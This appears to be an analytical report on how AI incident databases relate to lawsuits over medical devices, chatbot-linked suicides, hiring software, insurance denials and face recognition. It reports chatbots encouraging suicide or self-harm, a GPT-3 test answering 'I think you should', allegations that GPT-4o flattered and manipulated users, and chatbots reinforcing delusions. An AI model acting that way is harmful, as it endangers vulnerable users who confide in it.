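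Before suing Acclarent, Ralph's lawyer knew about the reports and the recall, but not whether the surgeon, the specialist monitoring her nerves or the device was at fault. In a petition with a 2023 case number, Ralph asked a Texas court to let her question the company under oath to find out. The trial court agreed. In *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, Justice Walker (2024) reversed that order on 7 June 2024 because Ralph hadn't shown that the benefit of the testimony outweighed the burden on Acclarent. Her deadline for suing the company was then two weeks away, and she sued that year without the testimony.

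MAUDE therefore held a usable signal before the first suit, although Reuters' totals don't show how many of the 100 reports had arrived by then. The recall preceded Ralph's suit by about nine months, but two suits are not yet a wave. AIID gave no warning, because its editors created the entry on Ralph's operation, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026), on 28 March 2026, after Reuters had published its story. They added Fernihough's case, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026), on 9 June.

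### Why most reports don't lead to a suit

Many adverse-event reports describe no injury. Malfunctions accounted for 91% of the reports that Babic and colleagues studied. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, but none mentioned harm to a patient. Medtronic reviewed the episodes and concluded that its device had missed only one.

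When a patient is harmed, the doctor is often easier to sue than the manufacturer. The patient has the doctor's name and records, and a malpractice complaint need not mention software. In most American states, a manufacturer can also meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, so a company that told surgeons about its software's limits can use that as a defence. Some injuries that involve AI will therefore reach court as ordinary malpractice cases, which people who track AI litigation have no reason to list.

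The trackers do contain few such cases. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) collects 12 entries on American health-care lawsuits from two trackers and 19 reported harms from the AIAAIC Repository. Most of the lawsuits were against insurers or state agencies that had used software to refuse or cut care. None of the 31 entries involved a claim against a physician over a decision made with AI. The sample is small, includes two lawsuits twice, and omits Ralph's suit, although she filed it in 2024.

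The other obstacle is federal pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Patients sue device makers mainly under state law, but Congress barred states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from the FDA's or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied that bar to lawsuits over devices that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, which is meant for high-risk products. Patients can still sue if they show that the maker broke the FDA's rules, and some courts count a failure to submit adverse-event reports as a violation.

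In September 2026, a federal judge in Texas applied pre-emption to a family's claims over a heart device and gave them 28 days to amend (Mealey's, *Judge Dismisses Case Alleging Defective Heart Device Caused Death, Allows Amendment*, 2026). Few AI devices have such strong protection. Nearly all, including TruDi, came to market through 510(k) clearance, which the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) does not generally pre-empt these claims. Even so, Ralph's lawyer told the trial court that he wanted testimony first partly because he feared a motion to dismiss on pre-emption grounds. Pre-emption can therefore discourage lawyers from taking cases that it might not defeat.

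Pre-emption didn't stop the lawsuits over Essure, which had gone through premarket approval. Bayer agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.6 billion to settle most of the roughly 39,000 claims.

### When lawsuits produce the reports

Essure also shows how lawsuits can increase the number of reports, an effect called stimulated reporting. A manufacturer that learns of an injury from a patient's lawyer has to report it to the FDA like any other. Law firms' advertisements can also prompt reports from patients who had not connected their symptoms with the product. Bayer stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of 2018. The FDA publishes the share of each year's reports that cite litigation, and the last column here excludes those reports.

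| Year | Reports on Essure | Citing litigation | Not citing litigation (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11,854 | 73% | 3,200 |
| 2018 | 6,000 | 73% | 1,600 |
| 2019 | 15,083 | 95% | 750 |
| 2020 | 16,086 | 91% | 1,450 |
| 2021 | 3,701 | 63% | 1,370 |
| 2022 | 1,606 | 44% | 900 |
| 2023 | 3,626 | 76% | 870 |
| 2024 | 803 | 27% | 590 |

Between 2018 and 2019 the total number of reports rose 2.5-fold, while the number that didn't cite litigation halved. A forecaster who used the total to predict lawsuits would therefore have been counting lawsuits already filed. In 2020 and 2021 Bayer also sent the FDA a separate batch of 57,802 events from social media posts it had received in the litigation. Most of the posts with dates were from 2014 to 2016.

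Who filed a report doesn't show whether litigation prompted it. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* (Zou, Davis and colleagues, 2023) examined 4,994 reports from the first ten months of 2018 and found that Bayer had submitted 90% of them, but lawyers were the original source of six of the ten reports that involved a death. Reports from 2013 to 2015 are a better candidate for an early warning because women who had the implant submitted most of them voluntarily.

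Stimulated reports can still describe real injuries, and some may correct earlier under-reporting. One lawsuit, covered by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2020), accused Bayer of burying complaints about Essure.

A drug study offers a way to separate the two effects. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, searched the FDA's drug database for reports of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, outside the jaw. They calculated a reporting odds ratio for each drug, which compares the odds that a report on that drug mentions the condition with the odds for reports on other drugs. A ratio of 1 means the condition is equally common in both groups of reports.

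For tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug and the subject of mass litigation, the ratio was 157.9. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of the reports. When Qi and colleagues counted only reports from health professionals, the ratio fell to 6.33, close to the 6.24 they found in Canada's database. Litigation had made the signal look about 25 times as strong, but an association remained. The same filter would be harder to apply to AI devices, because 73% of the reports Babic and colleagues examined had no information on whether the reporter was a health professional.

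Lawyers are now looking for TruDi patients. The law firm Parker Waichman cites Reuters' account of the rise in FDA reports in its publicity about AI device lawsuits. Morgan & Morgan's *TruDi Navigation System Lawsuits* invites patients to get in touch even if they aren't sure the device was to blame. If some of them sue, the manufacturer will have to report any serious injuries it first learns of from their lawyers. TruDi reports filed after Reuters published its investigation in February 2026 are therefore weaker evidence of a growing hazard than earlier ones.

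## Chatbots and self-harm: a few early entries before many lawsuits

Chatbots have no equivalent of the crash file or MAUDE, so anyone trying to predict lawsuits over self-harm had only databases built from news stories. Those databases held few cases before October 2024, when a Florida mother filed the first American suit over a suicide linked to a chatbot.

### What the databases held

The earliest warning came from a 2020 test in which Nabla, a French company, tried OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on mock medical conversations. The Register's *Researchers made an OpenAI GPT-3 medical chatbot as an experiment* (2020) reported that when a pretend patient asked whether to kill themselves, the model answered "I think you should". The AI Incident Database has a copy of that article and of a 2023 article that mentions a journalist who got a bot on the companion app Replika to advise him to kill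 himself. Neither case involved an injury, so no one had a reason to sue.

The first death to enter the databases was that of a Belgian father who had become very anxious about the climate. He died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversation with "Eliza", a chatbot on the Chai app, and his widow blamed the chatbot. AI Incident Database's *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot* is dated 27 March 2023, and OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) is dated three days later. Journalists at the newspaper De Standaard tried the same technology and found that it could encourage suicide, which was evidence of a continuing hazard. But the widow stayed anonymous, and all seven articles in the AI Incident Database entry date from 2023, with no sign of a lawsuit.

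A chatbot called Tessa drew more attention that year for giving unauthorised diet advice to people seeking help for eating disorders. AIID holds 46 articles on that incident, including iTech Post's *Eating Disorder Helpline Staff Fired, Replaced with Faulty AI Chatbot* (2023). A forecaster who ranked entries by press coverage would have put Tessa far above the Belgian death.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died on 28 February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google on 22 October. AI Incident Database's *Character.ai Chatbot Allegedly Influenced Teen User Toward Suicide* carries the date of the death, but its earliest sources are Garcia's complaint and the news coverage of it, so the entry gave no warning of the suit. The OECD monitor's entry, *AI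 Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024), is dated 6 November, two weeks after Garcia sued.

### From one suit to dozens

| Date | Event | Months since March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | News of the Belgian death enters both databases | 0 |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | 19 |
| December 2024 | A Texas mother sues Character.AI | 21 |
| May 2025 | A judge lets Garcia's case proceed | 26 |
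| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine sue OpenAI | 29 |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | 32 |
| January 2026 | Garcia, Google and Character.AI settle | 34 |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | 39 |
| October 2026 | Eight more states and four private plaintiffs sue OpenAI | 43 |

If the seven suits of November 2025 count as the first wave, the lead time was 32 months, close to the three years for Autopilot. But the signal was weaker because it was one death abroad, linked to an app that none of these suits concerned. Garcia's complaint, filed 13 months before the wave, was a far better warning.

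In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case refused to accept, at that stage, that the chatbot's words were protected speech, and allowed most of the claims to go ahead. According to AIM's automatic explanation in OECD's *AI Chatbot Incident Spurs Calls for App Store Accountability* (2025), this decision "confirms the AI system's role in the harm". That is a mistake, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

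Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. On 6 November two groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven suits for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. A Japanese log of corporate conduct, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (2025), summarises their claims from an Associated Press report. The plaintiffs alleged wrongful death, assisted suicide and negligence, and accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it flattered and manipulated users. The OECD monitor's entry, *Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Encouraged Suicides, Leading to Harm and Legal Action* (2025), records the filings themselves as an incident.

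AIID held one relevant complaint about ChatGPT before the Raine suit. Miranda Jane Ellison reported in April 2025 that the chatbot had let her write and submit a suicide letter during a crisis without stepping in. Her entry in the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot users experiencing suicidal ideation* has a lower number than Raine's, so editors probably created it first. The same list includes Sophie Rottenberg, whose mother wrote about her death in The New York Times in August 2025, and the entry mentions no suit. The title of the entry on Austin Gordon, a Colorado man, begins "Lawsuit Alleged". In this small group, some families went to the press and others went to court, and AIID's editors learned of the second group from their lawyers.

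Current counts of the suits vary by source. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) refers to "dozens of private suits" against OpenAI but doesn't list them. Bernard and Hendrix identify 16 from Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel, a dozen earlier complaints and four from 14 October. Tech Justice Law (2026) itself announced three that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. With the suits by Florida and the eight other states, the identifiable total by mid-October 2026 was at least 25, excluding the suits against Character.AI and one that British Columbia brought in September. California has combined many of the private cases into one coordinated proceeding, which a tracker could count as one case or as a dozen.

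### Estimating harm per conversation

A rise in lawsuits doesn't show whether chatbots became more dangerous. To investigate this, Mengesha and colleagues estimated harm and exposure separately for 2024 and 2025. Their method starts with a question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe (SORT). For this topic, they considered conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many per calendar year a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

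The search for a minimum figure began with the incident databases. A language model picked out the AIID entries that fitted the question and found two for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. It also estimated how many cases of harm each entry represented. These estimates added up to two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

Only six of the 12 entries from 2025 concerned individuals. Three described safety tests, in which no user was at risk, and three were composite entries that summarised a wider pattern. One composite covered OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and another covered chatbot characters whose design seemed to promote harm. Those two account for nearly all of the increase. The third, AI Incident Database's *Character.AI Chatbots Allegedly Impersonating Licensed Therapists and Encouraging Harmful Behaviors*, covered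 a warning by the American Psychological Association. According to its editors' notes, it draws on the Setzer and Texas cases, which have entries of their own, so a count of entries would include those two teenagers twice.

The language model wasn't the main problem. It agreed with human raters on the chatbot question about as well as they agreed with one another, although that check involved only four people and a single run. The procedure requires the analyst to abstain if either year has fewer than three matching entries, and 2024 had two. Mengesha and colleagues still treat the rise as support for their main estimate.

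AIM had a similar distortion, with eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed the composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Their main estimate instead uses OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users worldwide, as calculated in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

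Mengesha and colleagues started with the 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users who are American and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up to all chatbots. They multiplied each week's users by 0.15% and added up the results for the year. To estimate the number of harmful conversations, they multiplied again by the share of undesired responses, which they inferred from OpenAI's test results for successive models.

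| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly American chatbot users | 34 million (January) | 243 million (December) |
| Conversations at risk (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 60% to July, 20% in August and September, 8% from October |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful conversations per conversation at risk | 0.60 | 0.33 |

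Harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3. The change in harm per exposure is therefore:

(4 ÷ 12) ÷ (2.4 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.56

This is a fall of about 44%. The paper's conclusion is right for its inputs, but the division is printed upside down, as "3/1.7 = 0.55". Dividing 3 by 1.7 gives about 1.8, which would mean that chatbots had become more harmful per conversation. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls.

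### How far to trust the estimate

The 44% depends mostly on the assumed share of undesired responses. The number of users, the American share and the 0.15% appear in both harm and exposure, so they cancel when one is divided by the other, except that they give busier months more weight. The estimate that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore takes the estimated improvement in OpenAI's default model and applies it to every other chatbot.

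OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to make its models fail, and warned that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The true share of undesired responses in 2024 may have been far below 60%, in which case the figure of 2.4 million harmful conversations is far too high. The 44% ratio is less sensitive to this problem. If the tests exaggerate failure tenfold in both years, the true totals are a tenth of the estimates, but the ratio is still 44%.

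The ratio depends on how much the model improved, and OpenAI's measures of that differ. A fall from 60% to 8% is a cut of 87%. But clinicians who compared the new GPT-5 model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide found only 52% fewer undesired answers, which leaves 29% if GPT-4o's share was 60%. Using 60% for the months before October 2025 and 29% from then on, harm per exposure falls by only about a fifth over the year. OpenAI also estimated 65% fewer undesired answers in real conversations, but that was relative to a version of GPT-5 released in August, which was already better than GPT-4o on these tests. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings, so even the direction of small changes is uncertain.

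Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be off by up to a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by up to a factor of 1.5. This gives the ratio of 0.56 a 95% range of roughly 0.18 to 1.7, which includes a substantial rise. Their classifier assigned weights of 58.6% to "mitigating", 9.8% to "escalating" and 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

The agreement with AIID is also weaker evidence than it seems, because much of AIID's increase came from a composite entry about OpenAI's estimates, and the main calculation uses those same estimates.

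The largest gap in the data is on teenagers. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve them, and the first two suits concerned Character.AI, which had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. OpenAI's figures don't cover that service or its young users. A separate estimate for teenagers or for character apps might support the opposite conclusion.

Yearly totals also hide changes within 2025. Assuming steady growth in users, the same inputs give about 640,000 harmful conversations in July 2025 and about 120,000 in each of the last three months of the year. That would be slightly below the level of January 2024, when chatbots had about a seventh as many American users. The classifier can't detect such a reversal because it compares only whole years. The sharp drop depends on the doubtful response shares, but if it is even roughly right, the seven suits of November 2025 were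 filed after harmful conversations had peaked. Under California's two-year limit, families could still be suing in the summer of 2027 over deaths from mid-2025.

### Why the suits multiplied

At least two families sued in 2024 and at least eight plaintiffs in 2025. These known counts rose fourfold, while the estimated total of harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold and harm per conversation probably fell. The numbers are small, and the delay between a death and a lawsuit makes the comparison less exact. Still, growth in harm can explain only part of the increase, and the rest must come from what happens between injury and lawsuit.

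Chatbots leave transcripts, which make two of those steps easier. A patient can't see what a navigation system showed the surgeon, but Raine's parents had his conversations, and Rottenberg's family found hers after her death. Transcripts help a family notice the chatbot's part and blame the company, and they give a lawyer evidence before the case begins. Each suit also needs a particular person whose story a court can hear, so even four million harmful conversations can't support a suit unless a lawyer can identify such a person.

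Lawyers were also ready. The Social Media Victims Law Center already represented families in suits against social media companies, where plaintiffs had spent years developing a way to sue over software. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so those plaintiffs argued instead that features meant to keep young people online were design defects. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction and ordered them to pay damages. According to McGregor, plaintiffs in roughly 2,000 other suits were waiting for the outcome.

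The verdict matters for chatbots because their users make similar claims. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* identifies wrongful-death suits, the "death by AI" claims that some forecasters had predicted, as the main basis for product liability cases against makers of generative AI. Plaintiffs allege that companies designed their chatbots to maximise engagement and emotional dependence, and failed to warn of known dangers. Some now sue on behalf of people who never used the chatbot but were harmed by someone who did. The verdict showed that a jury would accept a claim about addictive design, which raised the chance of winning, *q* in the earlier formula, and made weaker cases worth bringing. It came after the suits of 2024 and 2025, so it can't explain them, and an appeal court could still narrow it.

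State attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of describing ChatGPT as safe when it was not, a consumer-protection claim that doesn't require proof that the chatbot caused a particular death. The states had already used this kind of claim against Meta, which settled in August 2026, two months before eight of them sued OpenAI. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) puts the settlement at $16.7 billion. The summary of Platformer's article says the approach won $942 million from Meta, so the two figures probably cover different cases. Either sum is large enough to interest other states. Forty-two attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, compared with nine so far against OpenAI.

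New laws may also bring more private suits. Washington and Oregon have passed statutes that require chatbot operators to guard against output that could induce suicidal thoughts, and both let individuals sue over violations. Forecasters can read these laws as soon as they pass, so they are an earlier signal than anything in AIID. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry, and in August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls. If such measures work, new injuries should fall before new suits do.

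### Harms that build up slowly

A suicide happens on a particular date, so it can become a news story and then a database entry, while other harms to young users have no such date. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. Two researchers coded each incident by hand for one type of harm to the child, one type of harm to society and one main cause.

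The largest group was sexualised imagery of children, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 and self-harm for 69. The self-harm count leaves out the Setzer case, which began the litigation, because Jiao and colleagues coded it by its outcome, as a loss of life under physical harm.

Jiao and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what gets reported. They expect the databases to under-count growing dependence, subtle persuasion and lasting emotional problems, which build up in private and rarely produce an event that a journalist can write about. Every account comes from a third party, such as a reporter or a regulator, and none from a child. The coders' agreement on types of harm was 0.73, where 1 is perfect, which supports only tentative conclusions. One product can also generate many entries. The gaps in the ranking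 are still wide enough that these problems are unlikely to reverse it.

The collection has four times as many incidents of sexualisation as of addiction, and it covers recommendation systems on social media as well as chatbots. Yet about 2,000 suits over social media addiction are pending. A forecaster relying on the incident counts would have ranked that litigation far too low, because the alleged injury develops over years.

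A Stanford-led team studied how this can happen with chatbots by analysing nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users. According to OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026), the chatbots often encouraged or facilitated self-harm, reinforced delusions and returned users' romantic feelings, and at least one of the users died by suicide. The sample is too small to show how common such harm is. But the users averaged about 20,000 messages each, which suggests that counting single conversations, as Mengesha and colleagues did, may miss harm that develops over many of them.

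OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning and that 0.15%, partly the same people, show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Each group is about 1.2 million people a week. The nine states now suing OpenAI don't have to wait for those users to appear in an incident database. The eight that sued in October allege that the company built ChatGPT to make people depend on it.

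## Hiring, insurance and face recognition: harms that lawsuits bring to light

Families who sued over chatbots could usually read the conversations afterwards. Rejected job applicants have no such record, and an insurer that stops paying for a patient's care does not have to mention any software behind the decision. The first public record of a harm in hiring or insurance is therefore often a lawsuit or a journalist's investigation, and incident databases take their entries from these sources.

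### How people find out

In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces job discrimination law, sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this when she reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. According to the EEOC, the software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants. The company settled for $365,000.

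Few people run that experiment. Derek Mobley, who sued the recruitment software company Workday in 2023, had only timing as a clue. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday has since told the court that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday offers this as evidence against the claims, but it also means that applicants can't infer from the outcome whether software scored their applications.

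Patients also depend on luck to learn about such tools. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care, had to list everyone who knew the facts. Their list includes a social worker at a nursing facility who told a patient, Jackie Martin, about the tool while helping him with a denial. The list is attached to Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*.

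### Entries made from lawsuits

AIID seldom includes a company's account of an incident alongside the press coverage. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found a formal response from the developer or operator in only 5.8% of the incidents added since AIID began collecting responses in 2023. If the first article about an incident reports a legal complaint, the entry will probably consist of the plaintiff's allegations.

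This makes the evidence circular, because a lawsuit leads to an article, the article leads to a database entry, and a forecaster then counts the entry as a sign that lawsuits are coming. The dates of four entries show how much this matters. Three of those dates are approximate, estimated from the order of AIID's entry numbers.

| Person | Harm | Lawsuit | AIID entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Wrongful arrest, early 2019 | November 2020 | 2022 |
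| Derek Mobley | Rejected job applications, from 2017 | February 2023 | About March 2023 |
| Erin Ralph | Sinus operation, June 2022 | 2024 | 28 March 2026 |
| Randal Reid | Wrongful arrest, November 2022 | September 2023 | About January 2023 |

Only Reid's entry came before the related lawsuit, by about eight months, because a New Orleans newspaper had reported his arrest. Parks's entry is the most misleading because, if sorted by event date, it would seem to give nearly two years' warning of his lawsuit, but editors added it more than a year after he sued.

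The circularity also inflates any correlation between AIID's hiring entries and hiring lawsuits, and merging databases can inflate it further. For example, the UnitedHealth suit accounts for two of the 12 lawsuit entries that Mansi and Riedl collected, because both of their trackers list it.

### Mobley v. Workday

Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* that Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says Workday's screening kept him out of more than 100 jobs. His case faced a legal difficulty because American discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was a software supplier to his prospective employers.

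His lawyers argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent, since the federal statutes define an employer to include its agents. The EEOC supported this theory, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted it as a valid claim. She ruled that if an employer hands a vendor a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates, the vendor can be liable for how it does that task. She distinguished software that takes part in the decision from a simple tool such as a spreadsheet. She rejected the alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

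The surviving claim was disparate impact, which requires a plaintiff to show that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, but not that the exclusion was intentional. The ruling mattered more to forecasters than any incident report because one vendor's software can screen applicants for thousands of employers. A single case against the vendor can therefore include people who would otherwise have needed hundreds of separate suits.

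In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective for the age claim, which let the plaintiffs notify other applicants and invite them to join. More than 15,000 joined. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a further attempt to have claims dismissed failed in June 2026. The plaintiffs have also asked for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which would include everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out.

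Workday answered on 10 November 2026 with two filings, one opposing the classes and one asking Lin to break up the age collective. To belong to the collective, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI features. Workday says there is no evidence of this for most of those who joined. It also argues that agency has to be settled job by job, because two companies built the three disputed features and each customer chooses whether and how to use them. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contains no ages. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

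The hearing could change where hiring ranks among kinds of AI litigation, even though the harm would be the same. If Lin breaks up the collective, its 15,000 members would have to sue separately, and few have losses large enough to pay for a case. If she certifies the classes, hiring suits could have more claimants than any other kind of AI suit for years.

A newer hiring suit does not require proof of bias. In January 2026 applicants sued Eightfold AI, another recruitment platform, arguing that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026, *AI Litigation Roundup*). The act requires disclosure and consent, and sets damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations. For a million applicants, the minimum would be $100 million, even if the software had treated everyone fairly. Courts have not settled whether the act covers such scores.

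### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg in May 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued in November 2023. They allege that the insurer let an algorithm, nH Predict, override doctors in deciding when to stop paying for care under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance programme for older Americans.

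nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth runs it. The dispute is over what happens to the estimate. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company calls the tool a planning aid. It says that care coordinators, of whom there are about 2,000, may approve care but not deny it, and that only its 122 or so physician medical directors can refuse. Potter, citing the health news site STAT, reports that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected length and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Both accounts could be true, since a doctor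 may sign every denial while the projection determines which cases reach the doctor.

The most quoted figure in the case is a "90% error rate", which the plaintiffs base on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information on the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be far lower. The 0.2% is also doubtful, because the first footnote in the plaintiffs' *Complaint* (2023) cites a study by the health research group KFF of insurance bought on the public marketplaces, where appeals are very rare. In Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the 3.2 million prior authorisation requests that insurers denied in 2023, and won more than 80% of the time.

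Those numbers imply at least 300,000 reversed denials in a single year. No incident database holds anything comparable. But appeal records don't show whether software played a part, and some reversals result from extra paperwork, so the records are a better measure of possible plaintiffs than of AI harm.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the state-law claims as pre-empted by the Medicare Act. He let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth could have broken that promise even if its program was accurate, so the number of wrong predictions is a poor guide to whether the company will lose.

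The court has since ordered extensive disclosure. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers documents from January 2017 onward, two and a half years before UnitedHealth adopted the tool, so that the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after the change. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on nH Predict's design and purpose, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, government investigations and its internal AI review board. It may withhold the source code, data and rules. A judge then gave the company until 29 April to produce tens of thousands of documents, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

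The public has learned little from the UnitedHealth lawsuit. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that the documents will not be public, and the court has left open whether nH Predict decides coverage. The filings mostly reveal the scope of the tool's use. UnitedHealth says it began using the tool for its members in July 2019 and uses it in skilled nursing facilities but not in rehabilitation hospitals. The strongest public evidence comes from a Senate subcommittee, which reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since it brought in naviHealth. naviHealth supplied staff and procedures as well as software, so the increase can't be attributed to nH Predict alone.

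The plaintiffs' theory of damages could widen the case beyond those who suffered medically. They want members whose benefits the tool cut off to recover the extra they paid for a policy that promised human review. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which bars damages that would in effect replace a price a regulator has approved. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows a second amended answer on 4 September, which suggests that the request succeeded. The schedule in force that August gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification, but the court has since issued new scheduling orders.

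### Two kinds of face recognition suit

Wrongful arrests are much easier to record than rejected applications. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020 after face recognition software matched his licence photo to footage of a shoplifter. He learned that police had used the software when a detective said the computer must have got it wrong. The New York Times reported the case that June, ten months before he sued. The city settled in 2024, paying $300,000 and agreeing to new limits on police use of the technology.

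By January 2025 The Washington Post had found eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. Each case has a named person, a date and a police file, so journalists and database editors can document it. AIID lists Williams, Parks and Reid separately. Its coverage is still slow, as the five-year delay over Kimberlee Williams's arrest showed, and nobody knows how many people never learned that software had picked them out. But a forecaster reading AIID would have correctly expected a handful of suits with modest payments.

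The large majority of face recognition lawsuits do not involve misidentification. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before they collect someone's fingerprint or face scan. Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015 over a feature that recognised their friends in photos. The company paid $650 million, and about 1.6 million claimants received at least $345 each. Facebook paid more than 2,000 times as much as Detroit paid Williams, but Williams received nearly 900 times as much as a Facebook claimant.

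### Why the law drives BIPA filings

BIPA sets damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, and a losing defendant may also have to pay the plaintiff's lawyers. Under the earlier formula, a lawyer takes a case if *q* × *D* exceeds *C*. A person whose face a company scans without consent usually loses no money, so *D* would be close to zero without the statute. Copyright law uses fixed sums similarly.

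Three legal changes then moved *D* and *q* sharply. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need not show injury beyond the violation itself, and hundreds of suits followed, many by workers who clocked in with a fingerprint. In February 2023 the same court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle, the defendant, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. The legislature overrode that ruling in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company.

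A worker who scans a finger twice a day, 250 days a year, for five years makes 2,500 scans. At $1,000 each, the possible award before the amendment was:

2 × 250 × 5 × $1,000 = $2.5 million

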